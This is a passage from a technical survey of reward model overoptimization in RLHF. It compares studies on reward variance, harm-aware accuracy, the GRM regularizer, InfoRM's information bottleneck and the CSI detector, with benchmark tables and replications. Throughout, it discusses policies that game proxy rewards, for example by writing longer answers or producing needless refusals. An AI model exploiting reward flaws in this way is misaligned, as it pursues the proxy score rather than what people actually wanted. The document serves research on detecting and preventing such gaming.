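| Correct verdicts only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

Here the most accurate reward model produced the best policy on all three tests. The other three reward models had also beaten the untrained judge, which scored 63.1 on the reward model benchmarks. They improved the policy on two tests but made it slightly worse on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow precise instructions. Each policy was scored only once, after 100 steps, so we can't tell whether any of them had passed its peak.

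Li and colleagues also found that a judge can be accurate despite bad reasoning, since a choice between two responses is often right by luck. When they removed the extra reward for good critiques, accuracy on one benchmark fell only from 77.7 to 76.7, but the share of correct verdicts that rested on an unreliable critique rose from 17% to 26%.

### Correct rankings can still be a weak signal

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but policy gradient methods such as PPO also use their size. They raise a response's probability by an amount that depends on how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose one reward model gives four responses the scores 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and another gives them 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Both models rank the responses identically, so they are equally accurate, but the first model's scores are all so close to their average that they change the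 policy very little.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this effect through reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. They proved that the time a policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

V^(−1/3)

where V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as to the proxy. Cutting the variance by a factor of eight doubles the bound. In the example with four responses, the variances differ by a factor of 900, so the bound is almost ten times longer for the tightly packed scores. Training can be slower than this, since the theorem gives only a minimum.

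The proof starts from an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient small. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training begins, so Razin and colleagues showed that it also changes slowly.

They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. The accurate model ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score. The inaccurate model gives one good response a score near the maximum and ranks all the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, it ranks only 0.2% of pairs correctly, the ones that include the good response. The policy still learns to give that response, in a time inversely proportional to the response's starting probability. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable number for every response,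 which is far simpler than a language model. The result doesn't apply to best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

To test the idea, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, and used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. They trained proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate but weak reward model by multiplying the gold scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. The table lists some of these reward models.

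| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold scores, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate but weak reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned proxies worked better than the gold reward. In longer runs with a learned proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback responses but not on the policy's own tended to train the policy poorly and cause overoptimization, although they would score highly on an ordinary benchmark.

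Before measuring the variances, the researchers rescaled each reward model so that its scores across all prompts and responses had a variance of 1. A reward variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the total variance is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts and can't help the policy choose a better response. The Bradley–Terry loss does little to control the variance between prompts because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

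After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the experiment included a reward model built to be both accurate and weak. The correlation with variance fell to 0.41 for a 1-billion-parameter policy, and to 0.26 when that policy had first learned from the reward models' training data. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for variance as a general predictor.

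The best reward model also depended on the policy. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which uses the hidden-state regularization of Yang and colleagues, scored 90.9 on the original RewardBench. With a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, it raised the gold reward by 0.278, while a reward model that scored only 74.5 raised it by 0.320. With the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, GRM did better, raising the gold reward by 0.124 compared with 0.097 for the other reward model.

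### Which ranking errors do harm?

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up by an overlapping group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked how individual errors affect a policy during training. In the simplest version of their model, each response has its own logit, a number that determines its probability. Under policy gradient training, the logit grows at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V_P)

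where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) is its proxy score and V_P is the policy's average proxy score.

Some errors are harmless because r(y) is below the policy's average. If a reward model gives two bad responses the scores −0.5 and −0.9 in the wrong order, and the policy averages 0, training still lowers the probability of both. Errors on rare responses also have little effect at first. An overrated response with a probability of 0.1% gets a hundredth of the push it would get at 10%. The nonsense that ruins reward model A under best-of-n might therefore have little effect early in reinforcement learning.

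That protection doesn't last indefinitely. Shang and colleagues proved that errors on sufficiently rare responses hardly change the policy up to a chosen training time, but the probability threshold for "sufficiently rare" shrinks exponentially as that time grows. Overoptimization tends to appear late in training, when their guarantee is weakest.

Other errors can help the policy. Suppose the best response has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more likely than the best one, training on the gold rewards first concentrates the policy on the mediocre response, where it stalls. A reward model that mistakenly scores the mediocre response at −1 lets the policy reach the best one without stalling. Similarly, a middling score for a bad but common response can do harm even if it is never the highest score, because the policy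 may get stuck on that response.

Shang and colleagues used these results to define harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the policy's average, since training would make that response less likely anyway. They tested it on four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters, training each policy three times against each of 13 public reward models.

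Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. For the two Llama policies, a developer who chose the reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy would lose 26% and 18% of the best available gain, while one who chose by harm-aware accuracy would get the full gain both times. For the OLMo policy, choosing by harm-aware accuracy would lose 22%, compared with 16% for ordinary accuracy. For the Qwen policy, the same reward model scores highest on both measures, and choosing it would lose 3%.

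Neither measure predicted the worst failure. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward had an ordinary accuracy of 82.8%, sixth among the 13 reward models. With one Llama policy it lowered the gold reward by 1.95, while every other reward model raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. It also made the Qwen policy much worse, but it was the best of the 13 for the OLMo policy. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the best for the two Llama policies and the Qwen policy but third from last for OLMo. Its results show that testing a new representation with a single policy is risky. They don't isolate the effect of regularizing its hidden states, because the reward models differ in their data and base models as well as their training methods.

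### Telling reliability from slow training

A reward model can easily look robust to overoptimization just because its training signal is weak. Suppose two reward models both follow the earlier reinforcement learning curve with α = 1 and β = 0.5, which peaks at a KL of 7.4 and a gold reward of 1.36. Under the first, the square root of the KL grows by 0.03 per training step, and under the second by 0.015. The first policy then peaks after about 90 steps and the second after about 180. At step 180, the second policy is at its peak, while the first has fallen to a gold reward of 0.85. On a plot against training steps, the second reward model seems to delay overoptimization a great deal, although the two policies have the same gold reward at every KL.

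An auxiliary loss or a constraint on the representation could keep a more accurate reward model from producing a better policy by shrinking the differences between its scores. Researchers should therefore plot gold reward against KL as well as against training steps. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, a perfectly accurate reward model with small score differences looked poor when results were plotted by epoch, but it reached a given gold reward at a much lower KL than less accurate reward models did.

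The scale of the scores also matters, especially with a KL penalty. Maximizing r/2 − λKL gives the same policy as maximizing r − 2λKL, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The policy then settles closer to its starting point and may never reach the region where the gold reward falls. Putting all reward models on a common scale removes this problem, but the signal can still be weak on particular prompts. The weak reward model of Razin and colleagues had the same overall scale as the others. Even when they equalized the average variance within prompts instead, the relationship between variance and training speed persisted, perhaps because reward models with the same average can still give barely different scores on some prompts. Papers should report how the variance is spread across prompts.

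Slow training can delay the peak but is less likely to raise it. In the example above, both policies eventually reach 1.36. If a new reward model takes the policy to a higher gold reward than the old one did, a weaker signal is unlikely to be the explanation. This comparison requires both runs to continue past their peaks. Best-of-n provides another check, because shrinking the scores doesn't change which response is selected. If a method delays the peak under PPO but not under best-of-n, slow training is a plausible explanation, although the two optimizers also expose different errors.

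Finally, one run per reward model is too few. When Shang and colleagues repeated their experiment on another dataset, training one policy against InternLM2-1.8B-Reward changed its gold reward by an average of −0.69 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.92. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a policy only when it satisfied both of two constraints. The policy learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, and results varied even with the same random seed because GPU computations aren't perfectly repeatable. The reward model also needs to be trained with several seeds, since two copies trained on the same data can rank held-out pairs the same way but score an optimized policy's responses differently.

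## Does preserving the reward model's ability to generate text delay overoptimization?

Yang and colleagues kept the layer that predicts the next word, which developers usually remove when they build a reward model. In their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), this layer, called the language model head, uses the same hidden states as the reward head. Making the network keep generating text while it learns preferences should help it retain more of what it learned in pretraining.

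In the original experiments, GRM ranked unfamiliar responses more accurately than an ordinary reward model did. The gold reward also kept rising during optimization against GRM, but levelled off or fell with the ordinary model. In later tests by other groups, however, the accuracy gain depended on the base model, and in one rerun of the PPO experiment the gold reward rose and then fell with GRM too.

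### How a new reward head can distort old features

The reward head starts with random weights. If the head is linear, with weights w, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the chosen response's representation is

−(1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)) × w

A training step therefore pushes the chosen response's representation along w and the rejected response's in the opposite direction. Early in training, w is still close to random, so the push has little to do with quality. The network can fit the training pairs anyway, because the head adapts to the shifted representations. But responses unlike the training data may shift differently, and the head then scores them incorrectly. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues described this effect in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), using theory and experiments on images.

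GRM adds a text-generation loss to hold the features in place:

L_total = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_reg

L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss, and α is only 0.01 by default. Yang and colleagues tried three versions of L_reg. The first is the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO):

−log σ(β log[π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − β log[π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)])

Here π is the language model head's probability for a response, π_ref is the original model's, y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses, and β is 0.1. The second version drops π_ref, so developers don't have to keep another copy of the model in memory. The third ignores the rejected response and only makes the chosen one more likely, as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

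−log σ(β log π(y_c))

This form of the SFT loss is unusual, but for a response of ordinary length it nearly equals the standard loss multiplied by β. If a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, then β log π is −10 and the loss is almost exactly 10. In effect, GRM adds the standard SFT loss with a weight of αβ, or 0.001. When Yang and colleagues used the standard loss with that weight on 400,000 pairs, accuracy was nearly the same as with their own version, but it was lower with a weight of 0.005.

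### From an adversarial policy to a text-generation loss

Yang and colleagues derived these losses by imagining an adversary, a policy that looks for the highest score it can get without moving too far from the original model. The reward model should fit the comparisons while leaving the adversary as little as possible to gain:

minimize L_reward + γ max_π [average score under π − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

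For any given reward model, the adversary's best policy has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and the adversary's payoff is β log Z(x), averaged over prompts. Suppose one response in 1,000 is nonsense that scores 1, while everything else scores 0. With β = 0.1, exp(1/0.1) is about 22,000, so Z is about 23. The adversary's policy then produces the nonsense 96% of the time, and its payoff is 0.31, compared with 0 if the nonsense also scored 0. Minimizing this payoff would penalize the rare, overrated responses that can ruin best-of-n.

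The problem has no minimum as it stands, because subtracting any amount from every score leaves L_reward unchanged and lowers the adversary's payoff by the same amount. Yang and colleagues fix the scale by requiring some set of responses to have an average score of zero. When these are the chosen responses in the training data, the payoff becomes β times the SFT loss of π*, plus a constant. They also rewrite part of L_reward in terms of π*, which turns it into the DPO loss without changing its value. Only the SFT term comes from the adversary, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why it worked best.

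In the theory, the scores completely determine π*, but GRM replaces π* with a language model head that has its own weights and shares only the hidden states with the reward head. The language model head can make the chosen responses likely whatever score the reward head gives the nonsense. The adversarial argument therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the reward model that developers actually train.

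A faithful version would have to compute Z(x), which Yang and colleagues considered too inefficient. They instead tried leaving Z(x) out and only encouraging high scores for chosen responses. This lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 64.5% to 63.2% with 40,000 training pairs, and raised it from 68.2% to 69.8% with 400,000. But Z(x) penalizes overrated responses, so leaving it out meant the experiment barely tested the adversarial idea.

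Another of their experiments fits the feature-preservation explanation better. They applied the text-generation loss to web pages, scientific papers and books instead of the preference data. The derivation doesn't explain why this would help a reward model. With 400,000 preference pairs, it worked about as well as GRM. With 40,000, it achieved half of GRM's gain on the HHH-Alignment benchmark and nearly all of it on MT-Bench. Training the model to generate any kind of text seems to provide some of the benefit. When comparisons are scarce, using text that resembles the responses the reward model will judge seems to provide more.

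### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar comparisons

The table compares three reward models built on gemma-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. The "frozen" one keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains only a reward head. The training pairs come from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets, so the held-out pairs from that collection are in-distribution. The other two tests use different prompts and responses. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot answers.

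| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM (SFT) | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM (SFT) | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
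| 400,000 | GRM (SFT) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 400,000 training pairs, GRM raises accuracy by only 1.1 points in-distribution, but by 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. HHH-Alignment has only 221 comparisons, so 6.4 points is about 14 answers. GRM improves accuracy on MT-Bench at every training size.

Pretrained features alone are not enough. Training on fifty times as much data raises the frozen reward model's in-distribution accuracy by less than two points, compared with six for the ordinary reward model. The network has to change to represent what people prefer, and GRM allows this while limiting how much the network forgets from pretraining.

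Direct evidence that ordinary training damages the features is weaker. Yang and colleagues cite the results with 8,000 pairs, where they say the ordinary reward model does worse than the frozen one on unfamiliar data. It does worse on HHH-Alignment, by roughly eight answers, but the two are level on MT-Bench.

In-distribution, GRM's advantage is similar to that of training on more data. With 8,000 pairs, it slightly outperforms an ordinary reward model trained on 40,000, and with 40,000 it comes close to one trained on 400,000. Interpolating between the table's figures suggests that an ordinary model would need about six or seven times as much data to match GRM in both cases. At 400,000 pairs, it would need only roughly twice as much, if its accuracy keeps growing at the same rate. On the two unfamiliar test sets, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beats the ordinary model trained on 400,000, so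 a single data multiplier doesn't describe the whole effect.

The choice of text-generation loss matters mainly when data is limited. With 40,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 71.6% for DPO, 76.6% for DPO without the reference model and 78.7% for SFT. With 400,000 pairs, all three were within one percentage point of each other.

GRM's default reward head also has an extra nonlinear layer that the ordinary reward model lacks, so a GRM with a linear head makes a cleaner comparison. On RewardBench, with 40,000 training pairs and gemma-2B-it as the base model, this version scored 69.5%, compared with 66.8% for the default GRM and 64.5% for the ordinary reward model. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, it scored 78.3%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary reward model. The gain therefore comes from the regularization and doesn't require the larger head.

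### What happened under optimization

For the optimization experiments, Yang and colleagues trained new proxy reward models on 20,000 Unified-Feedback pairs that a gold model had relabelled, so the accuracy figures above are for different models. They built some on gemma-2B-it and others on Mistral-7B-Instruct, and always used gemma-2B-it as the policy.

The best-of-n test used up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, which corresponds to a KL of about 5. With the 7-billion-parameter proxies, the gold reward reached about 1.5 under GRM and 0.5 under the ordinary reward model. Under the ordinary reward model, the gold reward stopped improving beyond a KL of 4, or about 150 responses, while under GRM it was still rising at the end of the test. Ensembles of three reward models also helped, but less than GRM did.

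This is good evidence that GRM reaches a higher gold reward at the same KL. It also suggests a later peak, since GRM's curve was still rising at the end of the test and the other had stopped. The test ended before GRM's curve peaked, if it ever would have, so we can't tell how much later the peak comes or how fast the gold reward falls after it.

Yang and colleagues didn't fit the coefficients of Gao and colleagues' formula, and the reported values are consistent with a wide range of them. Suppose the ordinary reward model peaks at a KL of 4 with a gold reward of 0.5, which means α = 0.5 and β = 0.125. (These are the coefficients of the best-of-n curve, not the ones in GRM's loss.) A GRM curve that passes through 1.5 at a KL of 5 and is still rising there could have any β up to 0.3. It would peak at a KL of about 14 if β were 0.125, but if β were 0.3, it would peak at 5 and then fall faster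 than the ordinary curve. Gao and colleagues linked β to unfamiliar responses, which GRM is meant to handle better, so fitting the full curves, extended to larger n, could show whether GRM lowers β.

PPO put more pressure on the reward models. Yang and colleagues trained the policy for one epoch on 20,000 prompts with no KL penalty. Under the baseline reward models, the gold reward began to fall early in training while the proxy score rose. Under GRM, both rose. A weak training signal probably doesn't explain the difference, because GRM also did better under best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters. But Yang and colleagues describe the gold reward by progress through training, so the results don't show at what KL it peaked under the baselines, or whether it would have peaked under GRM with more training.

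GPT-4o then compared the trained policies on 100 prompts. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, it preferred the policy trained against GRM in 68 cases and the one trained against the ordinary reward model in 27. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the counts were 73 and 21. This is useful support from a judge other than the gold model, although GPT-4o may favor long, well-formatted answers. When a user asked how to get a kite in the air, the policy trained against the ordinary 2-billion-parameter reward model summarized the conversation and told the user to do some research, while the GRM-trained policy wrote a long guide with headings and bullet points.

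Label smoothing, a baseline that discourages overconfident predictions, shows why accuracy and robustness need separate tests. On Mistral-7B-Instruct with 40,000 pairs, it raised RewardBench accuracy from 68.2% to 72.1%. But when Yang and colleagues optimized policies against a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained this way, the gold reward fell rapidly under both best-of-n and PPO, and the results were worse than with the other baselines.

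In another test, they flipped 25% of the proxies' training labels. Most of the baselines overoptimized more severely than before. Under GRM, the gold reward still peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterwards. But random flips are an easy kind of noise. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, for example, their mistakes all favor length, and keeping the pretrained features may not help.

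The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback, also shared its data source with every proxy and its base model family with the larger ones. GRM was better at recovering the gold model's preferences from 20,000 labels, but as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this setup would not detect mistakes that the gold model and the proxies shared.

### Does the accuracy gain carry over to other base models?

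*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) added GRM's SFT loss to reward models built on two Llama models, as a baseline for its own method. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) did the same with gemma-2-2b-it, the successor to the small model that Yang and colleagues used. The table shows how many points of accuracy the SFT loss added in each case, always with 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback.

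| Base model | Tested by | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2B-it | Yang and colleagues | +1.1 | +6.4 | +2.6 |
| gemma-2-2b-it | Duan and colleagues | +2.3 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Wang and colleagues | −2.7 | −3.7 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Wang and colleagues | +3.4 | +3.7 | +3.3 |

The extra loss still clearly helps the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it makes the 3-billion-parameter one worse on all three tests. Size alone doesn't explain this, since both Gemma models are smaller and still benefit. Each base model may need its own regularization weight. Yang and colleagues found that a weight of 0.1 already hurt accuracy on unfamiliar data.

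The large gain on HHH-Alignment mostly disappears on gemma-2-2b-it. This newer model scores 86.4% with ordinary training, compared with 73.4% for the older one, so it has less room to improve. A stronger base model may generalize better even with ordinary training.

GRM doesn't seem to fix reward models' most familiar weakness, a preference for long and well-formatted answers. Duan and colleagues tested the older Gemma model on RM-Bench, which has a hard subset where the worse response is longer and better formatted. The ordinary reward model got 33.6% of these pairs right and GRM got 32.0%, while guessing would get 50%. On the same subset, the correlation between score and length was 0.49 for the ordinary reward model and 0.48 for the DPO version of GRM. A policy could exploit this weakness in either model by writing longer answers.

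### Reruns of the optimization experiments

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy by PPO against the regularized 8-billion-parameter reward model. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model, the policy won 4.6% of comparisons before PPO and 5.3% afterwards, a gain of about six answers out of 805. A plain generative reward model, trained on the same preference data, raised the rate to 6.8%. The text-generation loss had improved the regularized reward model's accuracy by more than three points, but training against that model barely improved the policy. The comparison didn't include an ordinary reward model with a scoring head, so it can't show whether the text-generation loss helped or hurt.

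*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. It used the same policy, gold model and main PPO settings, again without a KL penalty, and trained the reward models on 20,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. In best-of-n with 2-billion-parameter reward models, the gold reward fell as KL increased under the ordinary reward model, but rose slowly and levelled off under GRM. This agrees with the original result in direction, though GRM's curve was less impressive.

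The results under PPO conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that GRM raised the gold reward quickly at first, but the reward then declined, much as it did under the ordinary reward model. Yang and colleagues found that it rose throughout. The quick rise is further evidence against a weak training signal, but the later decline shows that GRM did not prevent overoptimization within one epoch. Zhang and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.000005, while Yang and colleagues list 0.00001. This difference may have contributed to the conflicting results, as may the usual variation between PPO runs.

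Zhang and colleagues then made the test harder by training the reward models on a different preference dataset, Skywork80K, while still drawing the policy's prompts from Unified-Feedback. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, the gold reward under GRM fell as KL increased in best-of-n, but rose under PPO. With 7-billion-parameter models, neither GRM nor the ordinary reward model showed clear overoptimization. GRM is mainly meant to cope with unfamiliar prompts and responses, so the failure in best-of-n counts against it. But some of the fall may have occurred because the proxies learned the preferences in Skywork80K while the gold model learned those in Unified-Feedback, so the two could disagree even if every proxy had generalized perfectly.

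They also report that GRM is unstable. When they varied the regularization weight from 0.01 to 10, its RewardBench score ranged from about 45 to 65 and stayed below the ordinary reward model's. Most of those weights are far above what Yang and colleagues recommend, so poor results are expected there. The result at 0.01, the recommended value, is harder to dismiss, because Yang and colleagues found a gain of 2.3 points at that weight. The main RewardBench comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows a similar gain, but it reuses the original GRM figures, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

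Zhang and colleagues' final comparison does favour GRM, though indirectly. With GPT-4o judging policies on 500 prompts, the policy trained with their own method beat the one trained against the ordinary reward model by 75.7% to 23.8%, and the GRM-trained policy by 69.5% to 30.1%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the GRM-trained policy would therefore beat the ordinary one about 58% of the time, or 57% with reward models trained on 400,000 pairs. In Yang and colleagues' direct comparisons, the GRM-trained policy won 72% and 78% of the time, excluding ties.

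## Does compressing or constraining the hidden states help?

GRM is designed to keep a reward model's hidden states rich enough to generate text. InfoRM and batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR) restrict the hidden states instead. InfoRM passes them through a narrow, noisy layer that removes most information that doesn't help predict preferences. BSR adds a penalty intended to keep some hidden states from growing much larger than others.

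Both methods produced better policies than an ordinary reward model in their developers' experiments. InfoRM has stronger evidence of delaying overoptimization than BSR. In a simulation, the gold reward fell under an ordinary reward model but kept rising under InfoRM. In later tests with larger models, however, policies trained against InfoRM got somewhat worse at handling harmful requests late in training. Most of the evidence for BSR concerns ranking accuracy. In BSR's one test with a gold reward, that reward plateaued under the ordinary reward model rather than falling.

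### What the bottleneck lets through

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, blame overoptimization on reward models that fit the comparison data using features unrelated to what people want. Their remedy is the information bottleneck, an older idea in machine learning. They look for a representation S that maximizes

I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y)

X is the text, Y is the label showing which response the annotator preferred, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is large when S predicts the label well. The second measures how much more S reveals about the text once the label is known, and β sets how heavily that is penalized. A yes-or-no label carries at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the text of two long responses can carry hundreds of nats, so in principle S could leave out almost everything in the text.

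Neither term is practical to compute for text, so Miao and colleagues optimize a bound. They replace I(X;S|Y) with I(X;S), which also includes the information about the label. The two differ by at most 0.69 nats, so with β = 0.1 the change adds no more than 0.07 to the penalty.

The network then represents each response as a blurred point. For each dimension of S it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and it draws the value s = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. A small network turns s into the score. The training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus β times a KL divergence, which compares each response's distribution with a standard normal one. For one dimension, that divergence is

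½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every response incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise. Moving μ to 2 for a response adds a penalty of 2 nats, or 0.2 after multiplying by β = 0.1. Training should therefore keep a feature only if it lowers the preference loss by more than the penalty it adds. In one test, Miao and colleagues got the best policy with 128 dimensions and β = 0.1. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this reduces the hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 128.

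A policy can't exploit a feature that never reaches the score. But the bottleneck retains features that predict the training labels, and the features that policies exploit often do predict them. Suppose annotators chose the longer response in 70% of pairs. Length then carries about 0.08 nats of information about the label, and because it is a single simple quantity, it may take little capacity to encode. The bottleneck may therefore keep length, even though people wanted the detail and not the length. It could also discard a distinction that matters a great deal but rarely comes up in the comparisons.

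Miao and colleagues argue that InfoRM reduces length bias, because policies trained against it wrote much shorter responses on a wide range of datasets than policies trained against an ordinary reward model. That is encouraging, but a policy that had changed less during training would also have written shorter responses.

They also cite a theorem that uses the mutual information between X and S to bound the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data. The theorem assumes the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Optimizing a policy breaks that assumption, so the theorem is better support for improved held-out accuracy than for robustness under optimization.

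### InfoRM against a gold reward

In their simulation, Miao and colleagues used proxies with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, all from the Pythia family. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Vicuna, a chatbot derived from LLaMA. Because the proxies and gold model came from different families, they were less likely to share mistakes than those in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 20,000 AlpacaFarm prompts. The researchers trained one set of proxies on these labels and another on a copy with 25% of the labels flipped, then ran PPO for one epoch on another 20,000 prompts.

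With the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold reward fell late in training while the proxy score rose. Flipped labels made this noticeably worse. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising with or without flipped labels. InfoRM also did better than an ensemble that averages the scores of several reward models and subtracts a penalty for differences between their scores.

With the noisy labels, switching to InfoRM raised the final gold reward more than enlarging the ordinary proxy did, and InfoRM also improved with size. When the PPO prompts came from Flan, a different dataset, the final gold reward dropped sharply under the ordinary proxy but stayed fairly stable under InfoRM.

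InfoRM seems to raise the peak gold reward as well as delay it. Miao and colleagues compared it, on the noisy labels, with an ordinary reward model under a range of KL penalties. Raising the penalty coefficient to 0.001 made training against the ordinary model more stable, but raising it further reduced the gold reward. InfoRM did better than every setting they tried. If it only slowed the policy down, an ordinary reward model with a suitable KL penalty should have done about as well, since the penalty would also stop the policy before the gold reward fell.

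The gold reward was still rising under InfoRM when training ended, so how far it delays the peak is unknown. Random label flips are also a fairly easy test for InfoRM, since a bottleneck should be good at filtering out noise.

Held-out accuracy would have been a poor predictor of these results. In a separate experiment with 7-billion-parameter models trained on human preferences, InfoRM ranked 73.7% of held-out helpfulness pairs and 72.7% of harmlessness pairs correctly, compared with 73.6% and 72.3% for the ordinary reward model. Yet GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM-trained policy's responses to helpfulness prompts 54.5% of the time and the other policy's 12.0% of the time, with the rest ties. Accuracy on unfamiliar data was a better predictor, at least on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where InfoRM scored 46.9% and the ordinary reward model 40.6%.

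### Spotting overoptimization from outliers

InfoRM's compressed representation can also help detect overoptimization. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to flag responses with typical signs of overoptimization, such as needless refusals, answers that miss the point and repetitive text. They then plotted the responses in InfoRM's latent space, the space of possible values of S. Most of the flagged responses lay far from any of the starting policy's responses.

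Their Cluster Separation Index (CSI) turns this pattern into a number. It groups the current policy's responses into clusters in the latent space, finds the center of each cluster, and measures the distance from that center to the nearest response by the starting policy:

CSI = Σ |C_i| × d_i

Here |C_i| is the number of responses in cluster i and d_i is the distance. If 1,000 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the CSI is 500. If 100 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 20, the CSI rises to 2,450.

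When Miao and colleagues trained a policy against an ordinary reward model on helpfulness prompts, the CSI rose suddenly between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It stayed much lower when they trained against InfoRM. They suggest stopping training when the CSI changes by more than ten times its average change so far. This rule should catch a sudden collapse but would miss a gradual one, because steady growth in the CSI also raises its average change.

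The CSI doesn't work in the hidden states of an ordinary reward model, where responses are more spread out and some of the outliers showed no sign of overoptimization. Developers can still use it to monitor a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, as in the example above, but they have to train an InfoRM to compute it.

A low CSI is weaker evidence that the policy isn't overoptimizing when the policy was trained against InfoRM itself. If the bottleneck discards whatever makes a response bad, that response will look normal in the latent space and may also get a high score, so CSI would miss the reward model's error.

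### Larger models and more harmful prompts

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested InfoRM on four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and ran PPO on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They had no gold reward, so they tracked GPT-4's preference between the trained and starting policies during training.

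Under the ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate fell markedly late in training. Under InfoRM, it held up on helpfulness prompts but still declined somewhat on harmlessness prompts within the range tested.

The researchers added a penalty called IBL to the reward during PPO to address the remaining decline. The penalty is proportional to each response's Mahalanobis distance in the latent space from the starting policy's responses. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much responses normally vary in each direction, so a shift of 3 counts as 3 where the standard deviation is 1, but as 30 where it is 0.1.

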